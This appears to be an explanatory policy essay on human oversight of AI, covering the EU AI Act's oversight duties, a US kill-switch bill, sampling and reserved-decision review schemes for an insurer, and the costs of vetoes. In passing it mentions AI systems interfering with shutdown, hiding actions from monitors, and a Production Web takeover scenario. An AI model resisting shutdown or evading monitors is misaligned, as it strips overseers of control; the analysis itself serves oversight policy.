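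The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a remedy in which governments would first suspend AI agents until general knowledge had recovered, then permanently cap the accuracy of their advice. The cap would be hard to defend to a patient who got a worse diagnosis because of it. Compulsory professional training and better ways of sharing knowledge also reduce the risk in the model, and they are much easier to justify. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that knowledge is heading for collapse. AI could also prevent a collapse if it produced enough new knowledge itself.

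### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to describing a working veto. Suppliers must design high-risk AI so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its results, stay aware of automation bias, reverse a decision and stop the system. For some uses of facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match. Organisations that use high-risk AI must also ensure that its overseers are competent (Mondaq, *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The act doesn't set a minimum time per decision or specifically protect an overseer who overrules the system more often than the employer would like.

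The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the new dates are fixed, even if the technical standards are late again. A system already in service before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. The list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for life and health insurance but doesn't mention decisions on claims.

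The duty to train other staff has weakened. Organisations once had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it well enough. Since July 2026, they have only had to take measures that support this understanding.

For nuclear weapons there is only a political statement. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. The statement isn't binding and doesn't provide for inspections. It would also permit the second version of Flash War, in which people make the decision based on a false alarm.

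The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, concerns whole AI systems rather than single decisions. It would require developers to be able to cut off individual users, stop a model from running and shut it down completely. The bill covers models that used more than $100 million of computing in training and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, the secretary of homeland security could order a proportionate response. Such incidents would include a system interfering with a shutdown, hiding its actions from its monitors or pursuing a goal nobody intended.

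The developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail, but the developer could still go to court. Disobeying could cost up to $20 million a day, about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

Most of this power applies after something has gone wrong, so it limits damage more than it prevents it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January.

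### Choosing where to put the veto

An organisation can check some decisions rather than all or none. The table compares six designs for the insurer with 10,000 decisions a day.

| Design | What people can stop | Daily work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each act | Any decision | 333 hours at two minutes each | Reviewers hurry and agree |
| Sampling | A whole day's decisions, if the insurer holds them until the check is done | 10 hours for 300 cases | Rare disasters slip through |
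| Delay | Any decision that somebody objects to in time | Little, unless many people object | Perhaps nobody looks |
| Reserved decisions | A short list of serious or irreversible acts | 40 hours for 80 cases at half an hour each | Companies can split or relabel decisions |
| Shutdown power | The whole system | None on most days | Work stops if there is no substitute |
| Rehearsed manual operation | Nothing by itself, but it makes a shutdown bearable | Staff time for drills | It looks wasteful while the AI works |

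Sampling can protect against a general decline in quality. Suppose the AI normally gets 1% of decisions wrong. The insurer holds each day's decisions, checks 300 at random and releases the rest only if it finds six or fewer errors. It will release about 97% of normal days. If the error rate rises to 5%, it will hold back about 99% of days. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error. If they notice only 16% of errors, the insurer will release about 99% of the days with a 5% error rate.

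A sample of 300 decisions is unlikely to catch a single terrible one, which has a 3% chance of being included. The insurer can have people make the decisions that could go terribly wrong. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the actions of businesses' agents to be irreversible. If the insurer reserved the same share of its 10,000 daily decisions for people, they would make 80 a day. Spending half an hour on each would take 40 hours of work a day, about an eighth of the time needed to spend two minutes on every decision. Somebody still has to choose which decisions to reserve, and an AI that sorts cases could leave out a serious one.

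A delay takes little of the reviewer's time because the reviewer acts only when there is an objection. It also lets people outside the company take part, if the insurer has to tell them about a decision before it takes effect. Trading halts and waiting periods before a model helps build its successor rely on the same idea. A delay doesn't help if nobody has the information or the standing to object.

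A shutdown power is only credible if people can live without the system. In the version of Critch's Production Web in which the banks automate, some people ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, but the governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The Kill Switch Act partly accounts for this problem by directing officials to consider the danger to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to switch to a backup or an earlier version.

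Rehearsals keep people able to take over. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. Regular practice would also slow the loss of skill that the endoscopists seem to have suffered. For an insurer, the cheapest sensible combination is probably to reserve the most serious decisions for people, have them review a sample of the rest, and process some claims entirely by hand.

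### What vetoes cost

A human veto can add more errors than it removes. Suppose an insurer's reviewers catch 80% of the AI's errors but also wrongly reverse 1% of its correct decisions. If the AI gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, the reviewers leave 100 of those errors and add 95, so the total falls to 195. If the AI improves and gets only 100 wrong, they leave 20 and add 99. The insurer has then paid for 333 hours of review and ends up with 119 errors instead of 100.

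*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This is a good argument against having people approve every act of an accurate system. It is a weaker argument against reserving some decisions for people or giving them the power to shut the system down, because these powers also let people change course when they no longer want what the system is delivering.

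Vetoes also delay things that people need. American patients have to wait for their insurer's approval before many treatments, and in a 2023 survey by the American Medical Association, 94% of doctors said this delayed care. Doctors have their own reasons to dislike the rule, but sick patients do suffer when reviewers are slow.

A veto can keep a bad decision in place as easily as prevent one. The political scientist George Tsebelis argued in *Veto Players* (2002) that an existing arrangement is harder to change when more people have to agree. A staff veto protects human judgement before a company automates its claims department, but a similar veto could later block the removal of the software. Vetoes can also be bought. From 1652, a single member of the Polish parliament could end a session and cancel everything it had agreed, and foreign governments paid members to do so.

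Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) applies similar objections to Lieu's bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also expects developers to do no more than the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". This fear is reasonable, because developers have already adjusted some of their own policies to a legal minimum. But competition has also led them to weaken voluntary safeguards, and a legal minimum would at least limit how far they could go.

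### When everyone has to keep the veto

A company that keeps a costly veto loses customers to rivals that drop theirs. The two insurers with obedient AI dropped their human readers for this reason, although both owners wanted to keep them. If a law required both insurers to keep the readers, neither would lose customers to the other by doing so, and both would probably charge slightly more.

American and European rules already require at least two pilots on large airliners, so no airline can undercut another by flying with one. Some manufacturers want to let one pilot rest while the other flies alone for part of a long flight. The EU's aviation safety agency concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having both pilots at the controls.

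Requiring a human veto doesn't put companies at a competitive disadvantage if the rule covers everyone who sells to the same customers, including foreign suppliers and new companies. Inspectors also have to be able to check that companies comply. It is easy to count the pilots in a cockpit, but harder to tell whether a reviewer has read an insurance claim. If the law required only a signature, insurers would compete to get signatures faster, and doctors could end up spending 1.2 seconds on each claim. The law would have to set a standard for the review itself, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers must catch.

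No authority above countries can impose such a rule on them. Neither the United States nor China can see whether a person or a program would decide to launch the other's missiles, so each may fear that its own caution puts it at a disadvantage. An agreement could more easily cover things both can observe, such as keeping missiles at a lower state of readiness, which would also give people more time to check whether an alarm was real.

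Britain wants to make human control of AI an international principle. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20. Under its first guardrail, AI would do what people want, and people could tell when it was going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, checks by independent experts, and using AI for good while keeping it away from criminals.

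Burnham hopes leaders will sign the compact at a summit in November 2027, but he concedes in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that the world can't wait that long to act. The published outline doesn't specify who could stop an AI system, how quickly, or what would happen to a country that ignored the rules. The United States may not join. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes President Trump's view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Without the United States, the other members could still require human control over AI sold in their own markets, but they couldn't easily extend the requirement to American developers' laboratories.
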